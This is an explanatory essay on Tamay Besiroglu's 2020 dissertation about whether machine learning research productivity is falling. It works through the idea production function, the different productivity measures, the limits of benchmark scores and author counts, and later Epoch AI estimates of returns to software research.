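# "Are Models Getting Harder to Find?": Tamay Besiroglu's study of research productivity in machine learning

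## How economists measure whether ideas are getting harder to find

In a 2020 master's dissertation in economics, "Are Models Getting Harder to Find?", Tamay Besiroglu examined whether each researcher in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data, was producing less progress as the field grew. Besiroglu compared scores on 93 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare their models, with the number of people publishing, and found that productivity was falling. The dissertation's title and method come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a study of the wider economy by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). That method defines productivity in a way most readers would not expect, which affects what Besiroglu's finding means.

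### Growth divided by researchers

The method starts from an accounting identity:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × number of researchers

"Technology" here means whatever quantity the research improves, such as the density of transistors on a chip, the yield of an acre of corn or, for a whole economy, total factor productivity (how much output the economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital). A denotes its level, and L denotes research effort, the amount of research going into the field. Economists can't observe research productivity directly, so they measure growth in A and divide it by L.

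Much of growth theory since Paul Romer's 1990 model had assumed that this quotient stays constant, which would let a fixed number of researchers keep an economy growing at a fixed percentage rate indefinitely. Charles Jones, one of the four economists, pointed out in 1995 that the American record did not fit this assumption, because research effort had grown enormously while the growth rate had not. Defenders of the assumption answered that the totals might be misleading, because the economy might keep adding products, so that the number of researchers per product and the growth of each product hold steady. The four economists therefore looked at products one at a time.

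Computer chips are the best-known case. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is growth of 35% a year with continuous compounding, and the rate barely changed for almost half a century. To measure research effort, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017, the working-paper version) added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and divided it by the wage of a highly skilled worker. This gives the "effective number of researchers", the number of people the money could have hired, which rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate barely changed, growth per researcher fell to one eighteenth of its 1971 level. That is a decline of 6.8% a year, which halves growth per researcher about every ten years.

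The factor of 18 depends on which firms and spending are included, ranging from 8 on the narrowest industry-wide count to 26 on the broadest, but effort rises on every count. The blog Nintil reanalyzed the same data on the suspicion that heavy spending by Intel was driving the result. Counting only the chip manufacturer TSMC and the equipment suppliers, it still found an eightfold rise in effort between 1995 and 2015. Most of the other cases that Bloom and colleagues examined look similar, though one of their two calculations for cotton yields shows productivity rising slightly. For the American economy as a whole, effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s while growth per researcher fell by a factor of 41.

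Economists calculate research productivity by dividing growth by research effort, so anything else that slows growth also lowers the measure. An essay in the magazine Asterisk emphasizes this problem, citing a 2025 paper by the economist Teresa Fort and colleagues. They found that the average American firm's ratio of patents to research spending had not fallen since 1977, and may have risen by half. On that reading, researchers still find ideas at the old rate, but markets have become worse at turning them into growth. This is a serious objection to the economy-wide figures, but it matters much less for machine learning benchmarks, because a model's score doesn't depend on a market.

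### The idea production function

To say why growth per researcher falls, economists need an equation for how research produces progress. Jones's version, in the notation used here, is

dA/dt = θ A^φ L^λ

The left side is the absolute gain in technology per unit of time. On the right, θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall scale. The argument depends on the other two parameters.

- λ (lambda) governs what happens when more people work at the same time. At λ = 1, twice the researchers make twice the progress. Below 1 they duplicate or crowd out one another's work, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. At λ = 0.5 it takes four times the researchers to double the pace.
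- φ (phi) governs how past progress affects new progress. Above 0, earlier discoveries make new ones easier, the standing-on-shoulders effect. At 0 the past makes no difference. Below 0, each advance leaves the next one harder in absolute terms.

Romer's model is the special case φ = 1 and λ = 1, where the growth rate is simply θL.

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main calculations, mainly because dividing spending by wages already gives less weight to less talented latecomers, who earn less. They add that a lower λ would change how steeply productivity falls but not the direction. The first reason does not apply to Besiroglu's measure, which counts all authors equally.

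Now suppose technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, g_A and g_L. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate:

g_A = θ A^(φ−1) L^λ

The left side is constant, so the right side must be constant too. A^(φ−1) changes at the rate (φ−1)g_A and L^λ at the rate λg_L, and these have to cancel:

(φ−1) g_A + λ g_L = 0

which rearranges, as long as φ is below 1, to

r = λ/(1−φ) = g_A/g_L

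This ratio, r, is the returns to research effort. If r is 2, research effort that grows 5% a year sustains technology that grows 10% a year. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a methods survey from the research group Epoch AI, derives the same result but writes β for 1−φ, so r = λ/β.

For chips, r is 35 divided by 6.8, or about 5. For the whole American economy, r is roughly 0.3. So the sector with one of the most famous declines in research productivity also has by far the higher returns. Bloom and colleagues noticed this puzzle, and they attribute the fast decline in chips to demand for better chips, which drew in researchers so quickly.

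Estimating r from growth rates alone does not separate λ from φ. For example, λ = 1 with φ = 0.8 and λ = 0.5 with φ = 0.9 fit the chip record equally well, because both give r = 5. The method also relies on steady growth. Erdil and colleagues call it the "naive method" and consider it suitable for rough estimates, but warn that it can mislead when growth is uneven and λ is small.

### Two measures of productivity

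Bloom and colleagues count progress as a growth rate. Their measure is the growth rate per researcher:

(dA/dt)/A/L = g_A/L

Someone running a laboratory would more likely count the absolute gain per researcher:

(dA/dt)/L = g_A × A/L

The growth rate per researcher and the absolute gain per researcher can move in opposite directions. In steady growth g_A is constant, so the growth rate per researcher falls exactly as fast as L rises, whatever the value of r. The absolute gain per researcher is proportional to A/L, which changes at the rate g_A − g_L, or (r−1)g_L. When L is rising, this gain falls only if r is below 1.

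Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.5, so that r = 0.5/(1−0.5) = 1, and let the number of researchers grow 20% a year. Technology then grows 20% a year as well. If θ is 0.2 and both quantities start at 100, they double together about every three and a half years:

| | Start | After 3.5 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (L) | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Technology (A) | 100 | 200 | 400 |
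| Absolute gain per year | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Growth rate per year | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Growth rate per researcher | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| Absolute gain per researcher | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

After seven years the growth rate per researcher is a quarter of what it was, but each researcher still adds as much technology as before. If φ is 0 instead, r drops to 0.5. In steady growth, technology then grows only 10% a year, and the absolute gain per researcher shrinks by 10% a year.

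The amount each researcher adds per year stays at 0.2 in the table because two effects cancel at these values. Crowding reduces what each researcher adds, while accumulated knowledge increases it. If the laboratory had stopped hiring at 100 researchers, crowding would not have increased. By the time technology reached 400, each researcher would be adding 0.4 a year instead of 0.2, but the growth rate would have fallen from 20% to 10%.

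The two measures can give very different results on real data. For computer chips, growth per researcher fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Over the same period, transistor density rose roughly three-million-fold at the pace of Moore's law, so the number of transistors per chip that each researcher added in a year rose more than 100,000-fold. For the American economy, where r is well below 1, both measures fell.

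### Should constant effort give constant growth?

When the working paper appeared, the use of this specification as the benchmark was questioned in a comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* series. Matt Clancy, who writes about the economics of innovation, explains the concern in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an essay for the newsletter What's New Under the Sun. If a group of cooks invents one new recipe a year, the number of recipes grows by 10% a year when there are 10 and by 1% when there are 100. Growth per cook falls even though inventing a recipe is no harder than before, which corresponds to φ = 0 in the equation.

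Clancy gives a simplified illustration from farming in a review for the OECD, also titled *Are ideas getting harder to find?* Between 1980 and 2008, the amount of American agricultural research stayed roughly constant and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Yields started near 100 bushels, so growth slowed from 1.5% a year to about 1%. From the same data, economists who measure yield growth in percentages conclude that research productivity fell, while those who measure it in bushels conclude that it did not.

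In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) found evidence that productivity in whole economies normally grows by steady absolute amounts. American total factor productivity has risen each year since 1947 by about 2.45% of its 1947 level, with no sign of compounding. Across 23 countries and 129 years of data, a model with constant steps predicted productivity better than an exponential model in every country. These results undermine the assumption that economies naturally grow exponentially, but they don't imply that research productivity is constant. American research effort grew many times over during the same decades, so constant steps mean a smaller absolute gain per researcher.

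Clancy's first reply to the objection is that growth models already contain the cooks' assumption, applied to resources instead of people. In these models, a given quantity of real research resources (researchers together with their equipment, computers and libraries) yields a constant absolute gain. But as the economy grows, the same number of researchers has more resources to work with. In Clancy's example, a scientist earns $20,000 in 1950 and $80,000 in 2000, after inflation, and an industry's research budget rises from $20 million to $80 million. The budget would hire 1,000 scientists in either year. If half of it goes on equipment and materials, though, it employs 500 scientists, who have $10 million worth of equipment and materials in 1950 and $40 million worth in 2000. If resources per researcher grow in proportion to technology, so does the absolute gain per researcher, and the result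 is constant percentage growth. This gives a rationale for the benchmark that a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth, though the economy-wide data contradict that benchmark.

This reply is strong for a whole economy, whose technology level largely determines how well it can equip its researchers, but weaker for a single, rapidly improving product. Bloom and colleagues extend the argument to economies with many products, but in the model they rely on, wages keep pace with the quality of each product, and actual wages did not rise 35% a year. A chip laboratory with a fixed staff would have had better equipment each year, but economic growth alone would not have improved that equipment as fast as chips improved.

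Clancy's other, simpler reply is that people care about the percentage rate because they have grown used to it. They expect computers to double in speed every few years, and What's New Under the Sun includes rising machine learning scores among such expectations. Meeting them takes more and more effort, whatever one calls that. This is a fair defence of the measure, but it doesn't fully justify the title "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

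The absolute measure has its own weakness, since it depends on the units. If we count transistors along one edge of a chip instead of over its whole area, the figure is the square root of density. It grows half as fast, so r drops from about 5 to about 2.5 even though the history of chips is the same. A technology with r = 1.5 in one unit could have r below 1 in another, and the absolute gain per researcher would switch from rising to falling. Erdil and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether a measured series, its logarithm or its exponential should stand for A. Transistor counts and bushels have a customary unit, but a benchmark score, such as the percentage of images a model labels correctly, cannot pass 100 and so cannot grow exponentially for long. Anyone applying the method to such scores must first decide what to treat as the technology level.

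## What the 2020 dissertation measured and found

Besiroglu measured the technology level by the best results that models had achieved over time on 93 benchmarks, most of which test computer vision (56 of them) or language processing. In a typical vision benchmark, a model sorts a fixed set of photographs into categories, and its score is the share it gets right. Besiroglu measured research effort by counting the unique authors publishing on each subfield in two databases: Web of Science, an index of scholarly literature, and arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. Besiroglu then fitted an idea production function to the benchmark results and author counts to estimate how strongly crowding (λ) and past progress (φ) affect what researchers achieve.

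Besiroglu reported in an online thread in November 2020 that the stepping-on-toes effect was strong, so extra authors added much less than their numbers would suggest. A standing-on-shoulders effect only partly offset this, and research productivity fell by 4% to 26%, depending on the subfield and the model. Clancy writes in What's New Under the Sun that the number of authors in computer vision rose about tenfold without any visible increase in the growth rate of progress. The same held for language and for machine learning on graphs (data about networks of linked items).

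The thread implies that the declines of 4% to 26% are yearly rates, and Clancy's account supports that. If the number of authors rose tenfold and growth did not speed up, growth per researcher fell by at least 90% over the whole period, so 4% to 26% can't be the total decline. A 90% fall works out to 21% a year over ten years or 11% a year over twenty, both within Besiroglu's range.

Besiroglu's range is very wide. At a decline of 4% a year, research productivity halves every 17 years, and at 26% it halves in a little over two. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) quotes Bloom and colleagues' estimate that research productivity in the American economy halves every 13 years, which works out at about 5% a year. The low end of Besiroglu's range is therefore close to the economy-wide rate, while the high end is a much faster fall than even computer chips showed.

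Part of the uncertainty probably arises because author counts and record scores both rose over the period, which makes it hard to tell crowding apart from a shortage of good ideas. Crowding at least has a plausible mechanism. *Position* (2024), a paper urging machine learning researchers to publish their negative results, argues that the number of people in the field has made it inefficient. People in the same specialty work on the same problems and reach similar conclusions, and because failed methods are rarely published, others use time and computing power trying them again.

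### Which measure of productivity fell

Neither the thread nor Clancy's account makes clear whether the 4% to 26% refers to the growth rate or the absolute gain per researcher. Bloom and colleagues use the growth rate. In *december 2022 updates*, Clancy (2022) includes machine learning benchmarks among the technologies where the same proportional increase takes more and more effort, which suggests that Clancy reads the dissertation that way too.

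But Besiroglu's description of two opposing effects fits the absolute gain better. Dividing the idea production function by L gives

absolute gain per researcher = θ A^φ L^(λ−1)

As a field grows, crowding lowers this quantity and accumulated knowledge raises it, so the result depends on which effect is stronger. Dividing by A as well gives

growth rate per researcher = θ A^(φ−1) L^(λ−1)

Here both exponents are negative as long as λ and φ are below 1, so a standing-on-shoulders effect of ordinary size can slow the fall in this measure but can't reverse it.

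Two invented subfields, both in steady growth, show why this matters:

| | Subfield 1 | Subfield 2 |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| φ | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Yearly growth in authors | 25% | 20% |
| Yearly growth in technology | 10% | 30% |
| Yearly change in growth rate per researcher | −25% | −20% |
| Yearly change in absolute gain per researcher | −15% | +10% |

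All three declines in the table would fit Besiroglu's range. If the dissertation's figures describe growth rates, they mostly reflect how fast the field was hiring, and some of its subfields could resemble the second column, where each researcher adds more technology every year. If they describe absolute gains, r was below 1 wherever growth was roughly steady, which would be evidence of poor returns to research.

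### What benchmark scores leave out

A model that already labels 98% of images correctly can gain only two more percentage points. Record scores therefore flatten near the top, and dividing these shrinking gains by a growing number of authors shows falling productivity, even if the researchers are as inventive as ever. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that many benchmarks quickly approached this kind of saturation.

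Besiroglu anticipated the objection and estimated how productivity would have changed without the ceiling. Most of the estimates were still declines of more than 10% a year, so saturation is unlikely to explain the whole result. However, any such correction requires an assumption about what a score would have been on a test with no upper limit, and that assumption can greatly affect the estimate.

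The later paper *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) assumes that the hardest parts of a problem are making initial progress and perfecting the result. It therefore defines the technology level as the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Improving from 50% to 60% accuracy raises this ratio by half, from 1 to 1.5. Going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles it, from 49 to 99, although the score rises by only about 1%. So near the ceiling, the same record can look like stagnation or rapid growth, depending on how scores are converted into technology levels.

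Benchmark gains also tended to come in unforeseen bursts, according to the 2022 study of saturation. A yearly rate calculated over a short record therefore depends on whether that record includes a burst, which is a particular problem for benchmarks that were only a few years old in 2020.

Another objection is that research produces new abilities as well as better scores on old tests. Clancy's review for the OECD describes a general version of this objection by Guzey and Rischel (2021), who argue that technological progress is mostly the creation of new categories of technology. For example, people invented the automobile instead of breeding ever faster horses, so research productivity measured by horse speed would have appeared to collapse.

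Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, tried to build a measure without this limitation. Their index covers 8,858 combinations of task and dataset, and it rises when a model sets a new record or researchers introduce a new benchmark. It grows by roughly 25% a year, doubling every two and a half to three years. If the number of researchers grew more slowly than that, the absolute gain per researcher on this index was rising. Percentage growth per researcher would still have fallen if the index grew at a roughly constant rate while the number of researchers increased.

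The index is also biased, but in the opposite direction from Besiroglu's. It gives more weight to benchmarks with more contributions, and it counts every new benchmark as progress, even one that doesn't test a new ability. A larger field will therefore raise the index just by being more active.

### What author counts leave out

Besiroglu compares scores on individual benchmarks with the number of authors in a whole subfield. Many of those authors were not trying to beat any of the 93 records. This doesn't bias the comparison if their share stays constant, but as researchers spread out over more tasks, the effort behind each benchmark grows more slowly than the subfield. Bloom and colleagues studied products one at a time to avoid this kind of problem, but counting authors by subfield partly reintroduces it.

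Clancy tests such objections by asking how large the effect would need to be. Corn research grew between 6-fold and 20-fold, so its productivity could have stayed constant only if the share of research aimed at raising yields fell by 83% to 95%, which Clancy finds hard to believe. The number of computer vision authors grew tenfold, so the share working towards the benchmarks would need to have fallen by 90%. This is easier to believe of a young field that keeps inventing tasks than of corn, but it is still a very large shift. A smaller shift would reduce the measured decline in productivity but not eliminate it.

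Counting every author equally also overstates the growth in effort if newcomers contribute less than established researchers. Suppose a subfield grows tenfold in ten years and each newcomer is half as productive as an established researcher. Effective effort then rises 5.5-fold. If technology grows steadily, growth per researcher falls by 16% a year instead of 21%, and the decline would disappear only if newcomers contributed nothing.

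Besiroglu and colleagues trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict, from the track records of each paper's authors, how often others would cite the paper and how prestigious a journal or conference would publish it. The network's score for a team predicted more than 55% of the variation in these outcomes, four to five times as much as common measures such as the number of earlier publications. For papers by junior researchers, most of the common measures had little or no predictive power. The network's designers acknowledge that it predicts reputation rather than scientific merit, but its results suggest that counting authors misses large differences between teams.

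Changes in publishing habits falsely add some growth to the count of unique authors. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) raises two worries about arXiv data. As the site becomes more popular, it may attract authors with weaker ties to research, and the number of authors per paper keeps growing. If laboratories started listing people as authors whom they would once have thanked in a footnote, the count would rise without any extra research. Adding Web of Science data should identify researchers who had published elsewhere before joining arXiv, but it doesn't correct for looser authorship rules.

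These objections all imply that effort grew more slowly than the author counts suggest, but the omission of computing power could mean that total inputs grew faster. Besiroglu and colleagues cite earlier work by Thompson, which found that the amount of computation used explained 71% of the variation in performance on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. The computation behind milestone models had been doubling about every six months since deep learning (the training of large, many-layered neural networks) took off. If much of the progress came from faster and more plentiful chips, total inputs grew faster than the number of researchers, and progress per unit of input fell by more than the dissertation estimated. Later estimates, including Besiroglu's own, treat computing power as a separate input.

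Finally, subfields borrow ideas from one another. Techniques that improved ImageNet scores have usually worked elsewhere too, including in language, audio and game playing. Vision researchers in turn adopted the Transformer, a neural network design already ubiquitous in machine translation. An author count for vision leaves out the language researchers who contributed to progress in vision. When a borrowed idea raises vision scores, the fitted equation may attribute the gain to vision's own accumulated knowledge and so overstate the standing-on-shoulders effect. It is hard to say how much this distorts the yearly declines, because the subfields that supplied the ideas were growing too.

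### Two studies of publication records

Other researchers have looked for signs of falling productivity in publications alone. Charlie Harrison's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* (2024), tests for a "burden of knowledge". The theory is that as knowledge accumulates, each researcher masters a smaller part of it, so people specialise and work in larger teams. Harrison collected 5,186 papers from 12 long-established journals and conferences, and 1,422 arXiv papers with more than 15 citations, all published from 1983 to 2023. The average numbers of authors and references per paper both rose, and rose faster in the arXiv group.

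A commenter objected that academic customs could explain both trends, because graduate students now have to produce more papers and can do so by collaborating, and norms about how many works to cite have changed. The commenter also expected the number of papers to have risen faster than the number of researchers, which by the same logic would make ideas look easier to find. Harrison conceded that the post had dismissed cultural explanations too strongly and called its evidence a "weak update" on a fairly strong prior belief. Harrison's best reply was that patent teams have grown too, and academic customs don't apply to patents.

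The commenter's objection seems right. The burden of knowledge predicts larger teams, but looser standards for authorship would also produce them, and the post has no measure of progress to compare team size with. Papers from 2023 also had little time to collect the more than 15 citations that the arXiv sample requires, so the recent papers that qualify may come disproportionately from large, well-known laboratories.

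A much larger study, *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026), analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. It treats each noun in a title or abstract as an idea if the noun appears in at least ten papers in two consecutive years. An idea "dies" after three years without meeting that standard. New ideas surged after AlexNet, the vision model that started the deep learning boom in 2012, and again after the Transformer in 2017. Each surge faded, and the number of active ideas then dropped below the plateau of a fitted growth curve, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. The number has begun to bend downward again in the era of large language models, though Lu and colleagues consider those years too few for a firm conclusion.

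Lu and colleagues attribute this exhaustion to concentration. They argue that ten thousand researchers who converge on one approach explore fewer than ten thousand directions. This resembles the stepping-on-toes effect, except that Besiroglu's equation has a fixed λ, whereas here crowding would get worse after each breakthrough as more people take up the winning approach. As evidence, they measure how unevenly papers are distributed over keywords, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (completely concentrated). The figure had been flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017.

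The evidence for narrowing attention is stronger than the evidence for exhaustion. Nouns are a crude measure of ideas, and a field that settles on common terms will use fewer nouns even if its researchers have just as many ideas. Each growth curve also has six adjustable parameters, and the cycle from 2012 to 2017 has only about six yearly observations, so a close fit to that cycle is weak evidence for the curve.

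Lu and colleagues counted 918,862 moves by authors between AI, computer systems and theory, 54% of them into AI. Some of the growth in AI authors therefore came from experienced people who were new to the subject. Besiroglu's author counts give these people full weight from their first AI paper, however long they take to become productive.

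## Later estimates that add computing power and software efficiency

After 2020, Besiroglu worked on the same questions with colleagues at MIT and Epoch AI. Their 2022 paper added computing power to the production function. A 2024 paper replaced benchmark scores with software efficiency, which is how little computation or data an algorithm needs to reach a given level of performance.

### Adding computing power

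Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, studied 136 computer vision models. Of these, 96 sort the photographs in ImageNet and 40 locate objects in pictures from another benchmark, MS COCO. Their equation splits research effort into two inputs:

dA/dt = θ A^φ S^γ C^κ

S is the human capital of the team behind a model, estimated from its members' track records, and C is the computation used to train the model. The exponents γ (gamma) and κ (kappa) are elasticities. Each is the percentage by which progress speeds up when its input rises by 1%.

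Because benchmark scores have a ceiling, they used the ratio of right answers to wrong ones as the technology level A, which makes a model's accuracy

P = A/(1+A)

For example, raising accuracy from 90% to 95% increases A from 9 to 19, while raising it from 50% to 55% increases A only from 1 to 1.22. The formula fits the common finding in machine learning that errors fall by the same proportion each time computation is multiplied by a given factor.

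Besiroglu and colleagues measured each model's improvement over the models researchers were then trying to beat, and compared teams working in the same year. Across both tasks, the elasticity was about 0.15 to 0.18 for computation and 0.28 to 0.30 for human capital. Ten times the computation was therefore associated with 40% to 50% faster progress, and twice the human capital with 21% to 23%.

These elasticities suggest that a count of authors leaves out a great deal. The computation used for milestone models was quadrupling every year. If the elasticities also hold over time, that growth alone would speed up progress by 22% to 28% a year. A tenfold increase in a field's authors over ten years would add only about 7% a year. When an equation includes authors but not computation, the effect of computation can end up in the estimates for other factors. The dissertation may therefore have overstated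 what additional authors achieve (λ), how much past progress helps (φ), or both.

However, the human capital elasticity is not a new estimate of λ. Teams working in the same year all face the same competitors, so comparing them can't show how much competition slows them all down. Human capital also has no natural unit, so "twice the human capital" is hard to interpret. The computation figures cover only the final training run, not the trial runs before it, which probably makes computation look less important than it was. On the other hand, the sample includes only papers that reported enough detail to estimate computation, and their teams may have used it unusually well.

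Comparing teams within a year also leaves φ unknown, because they all build on the same published knowledge. The 2022 paper therefore does not estimate r, the returns to research effort.

### Replacing scores with software efficiency

In 2024, Erdil and colleagues, including Besiroglu, used software efficiency as the technology level because the computation needed to reach a given benchmark score can keep falling, while the score itself can't pass 100%.

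Their best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program. Its developers estimate how much each new version adds to the program's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, and how much the rating would rise on a faster computer. Erdil and colleagues compared the two to express each improvement as an equivalent increase in computing power, with about 99 rating points equal to a doubling. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day to check proposed changes.

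Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests grew 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. But when Erdil and colleagues fitted the whole production function to the data, they found an r of only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

The simple division goes wrong because it assumes steady growth. Suppose the developers had run the same number of tests every day for ten years. The program would still have improved, though more and more slowly, and dividing that improvement by zero growth in effort would give infinite returns. The simple ratio is too high whenever part of the growth in technology comes from effort that was already in place.

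The Stockfish estimate is below 1, but it is uncertain enough that the true value could be above 1. The number of tests is also closer to a count of experiments than of people. Developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case testing would appear to speed up progress more than it does.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of efficiency growth over the whole period, a single data point for output in each case. One was computer vision, and another was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The others were SAT solvers, which work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming, which finds the best plan under given constraints. Research effort was the number of authors publishing on each subject. Erdil and colleagues started from a very wide range of possible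 values for r, with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37, and used the data to narrow it:

| | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90% range | Growth rates divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

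All four medians are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1, and the data behind that estimate are weak. Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time by combining the pace of Moore's law with another paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

The medians for vision and reinforcement learning are also very close to the simple ratios in the last column. For Stockfish, the simple ratio was almost three times too high. With one data point per field, nobody can check whether the same error affects these estimates. Epoch AI's article on the results, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, gives the most weight to Stockfish for this reason. Even so, *GATE* (2025), an Epoch AI model of the economic effects of automation, uses a default of 1.25 for the returns to software research.

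Measuring software efficiency distinguishes progress due to better algorithms from progress due to bigger training runs. But these author counts, like the dissertation's, leave out the computation that researchers use for experiments, so the returns to all research inputs together may be lower than the table suggests.

### Separating crowding from past progress

Erdil and colleagues also re-analysed the American data that Bloom and colleagues had used. In logarithms, the production function becomes

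log(growth rate) = log θ + (φ−1) log A + λ log L

To estimate φ and λ separately, economists need periods when technology and research effort moved differently. In the US data from 1948 to 2014, they rose almost together, with a correlation of 0.974. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ reduces the useful number of observations to 1−ρ² of the total, which here is about 5%. The 67 years of data are therefore worth about three independent observations.

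The best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. Erdil and colleagues tested whether research effort influenced productivity and got a p-value of 0.13. If research effort had no influence, chance would produce evidence at least this strong about 13% of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5%, so the data do not establish that additional research raised American productivity.

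They also don't show that more research has no effect on progress, since such a high correlation would hide a real effect too. If we assume more research speeds up progress, the data give an r of about 0.25, close to the roughly 0.3 that Bloom and colleagues found.

The dissertation's separate estimates of λ and φ may face the same difficulty. By the same rule of thumb, if author counts and record scores had a correlation of 0.9, ten yearly records would be worth only about two independent observations. Besiroglu's 93 benchmarks, in subfields that grew at different speeds, should have helped. Stockfish shows that separate estimates are possible when effort and technology move less closely together. Still, the finding that growth per researcher fell is more secure than the explanation that strong crowding outweighed the benefits of past progress, because calculating growth per researcher requires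 no estimate of either effect.

### How productivity can fall while r is above 1

An r of about 1.45 in computer vision may contradict the dissertation's finding that productivity was falling by 4% to 26% a year, depending on how we count progress.

Efficiency that doubles every nine months grows by 0.92 log points a year (the growth rate with continuous compounding). If growth was steady, dividing by r gives the growth in research effort:

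0.92 / 1.45 = 0.64 log points a year

That means the number of authors rose by about 90% a year. Since efficiency kept growing at the same rate, growth per researcher fell by 0.64 log points, or nearly half, every year, so each percentage point of improvement took more and more researchers. The absolute gain per researcher, meaning how much each one added to what a given computer could do, still rose by 0.92 − 0.64 = 0.28 log points, or about a third, every year.

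The two results are compatible if the dissertation's figures describe growth rates. They conflict if the figures describe absolute gains, although the studies also measured technology differently.

Growth per researcher falls by nearly half each year, which is steeper than anything in the dissertation, probably because Erdil and colleagues counted only authors whose work involved both computer vision and deep learning. This group was very small in 2012. If a broader count rose tenfold in ten years, or 0.23 log points a year, growth per researcher would fall by 21% a year, within the dissertation's range, but r would be 4 instead of 1.45. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that both narrow and broad counts can be defended, and that the choice matters most in new fields. For computer vision, the choice of count matters more than the statistical uncertainty in the table.

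### Newer measurements of software efficiency

Since the 2024 paper, most of this research has moved to language models. An earlier study by Ho, Besiroglu and others estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given performance fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a faster rate for more recent models. They combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability so that they could keep measuring progress after models saturated any single test. To separate software from computing power, they used families of Llama models, which Meta trained with the same methods at different sizes, to estimate how much capability extra computation provides. They attributed the rest of the improvement to software.

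Their central estimate is that the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. But the estimate is based on only three families, and its range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall each year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the highest figure. It estimates that the computation needed to match an earlier model falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient algorithms with enormous amounts of computation. This is a good objection if the aim is to measure research progress, because comparing later models with inefficient ones makes the improvement look larger than it is.

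This disagreement also affects r. A threefold yearly improvement is 1.1 log points and a sixtyfold improvement is 4.1, so the second gives an r almost four times as high for the same growth in research effort.

Some of the measured progress in software may actually come from larger computers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the gains of 2012 to 2023, which the earlier study had put at 22,000-fold. They trained small language models with and without particular innovations, which together reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. Multiplying the separate improvements predicted a factor of 21.7, but combining the innovations achieved only 7.9, so the gains overlapped.

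Unlike most of the other innovations, the Transformer gave a larger advantage as computation increased. Its advantage over an older design, the LSTM, was about eightfold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher level that took more computation to reach. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the computing levels of 2023 and found that the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data together accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct (measured in logarithms). This is a long extrapolation, since their largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and leading models in 2023 had thousands of times as many.

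If they are right, existing estimates of r are probably too high. Suppose researchers invent a design that cuts the computing power needed by a factor of 10 on small computers and 100 on large ones, and then stop working. As laboratories move from small computers to large ones, measured software efficiency will rise another tenfold without any further research. Dividing that growth by research effort wrongly attributes the effect of larger computers to research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the same concern about the existing estimates, all of which come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly.

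It also notes that those estimates concern training efficiency, and that the efficiency of running a finished model may respond differently to research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that running efficiency improves about threefold a year for models that anyone can download and run, a figure it considers conservative. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimated returns of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) for the efficiency with which AI systems carry out research tasks they can already do. Tadepalli found that published rates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, more than any other input to the calculation.

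### Faster progress since 2024

AI capabilities have improved faster since the dissertation, particularly after September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The best score on an index that Epoch AI calculates with the Rosetta Stone method has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

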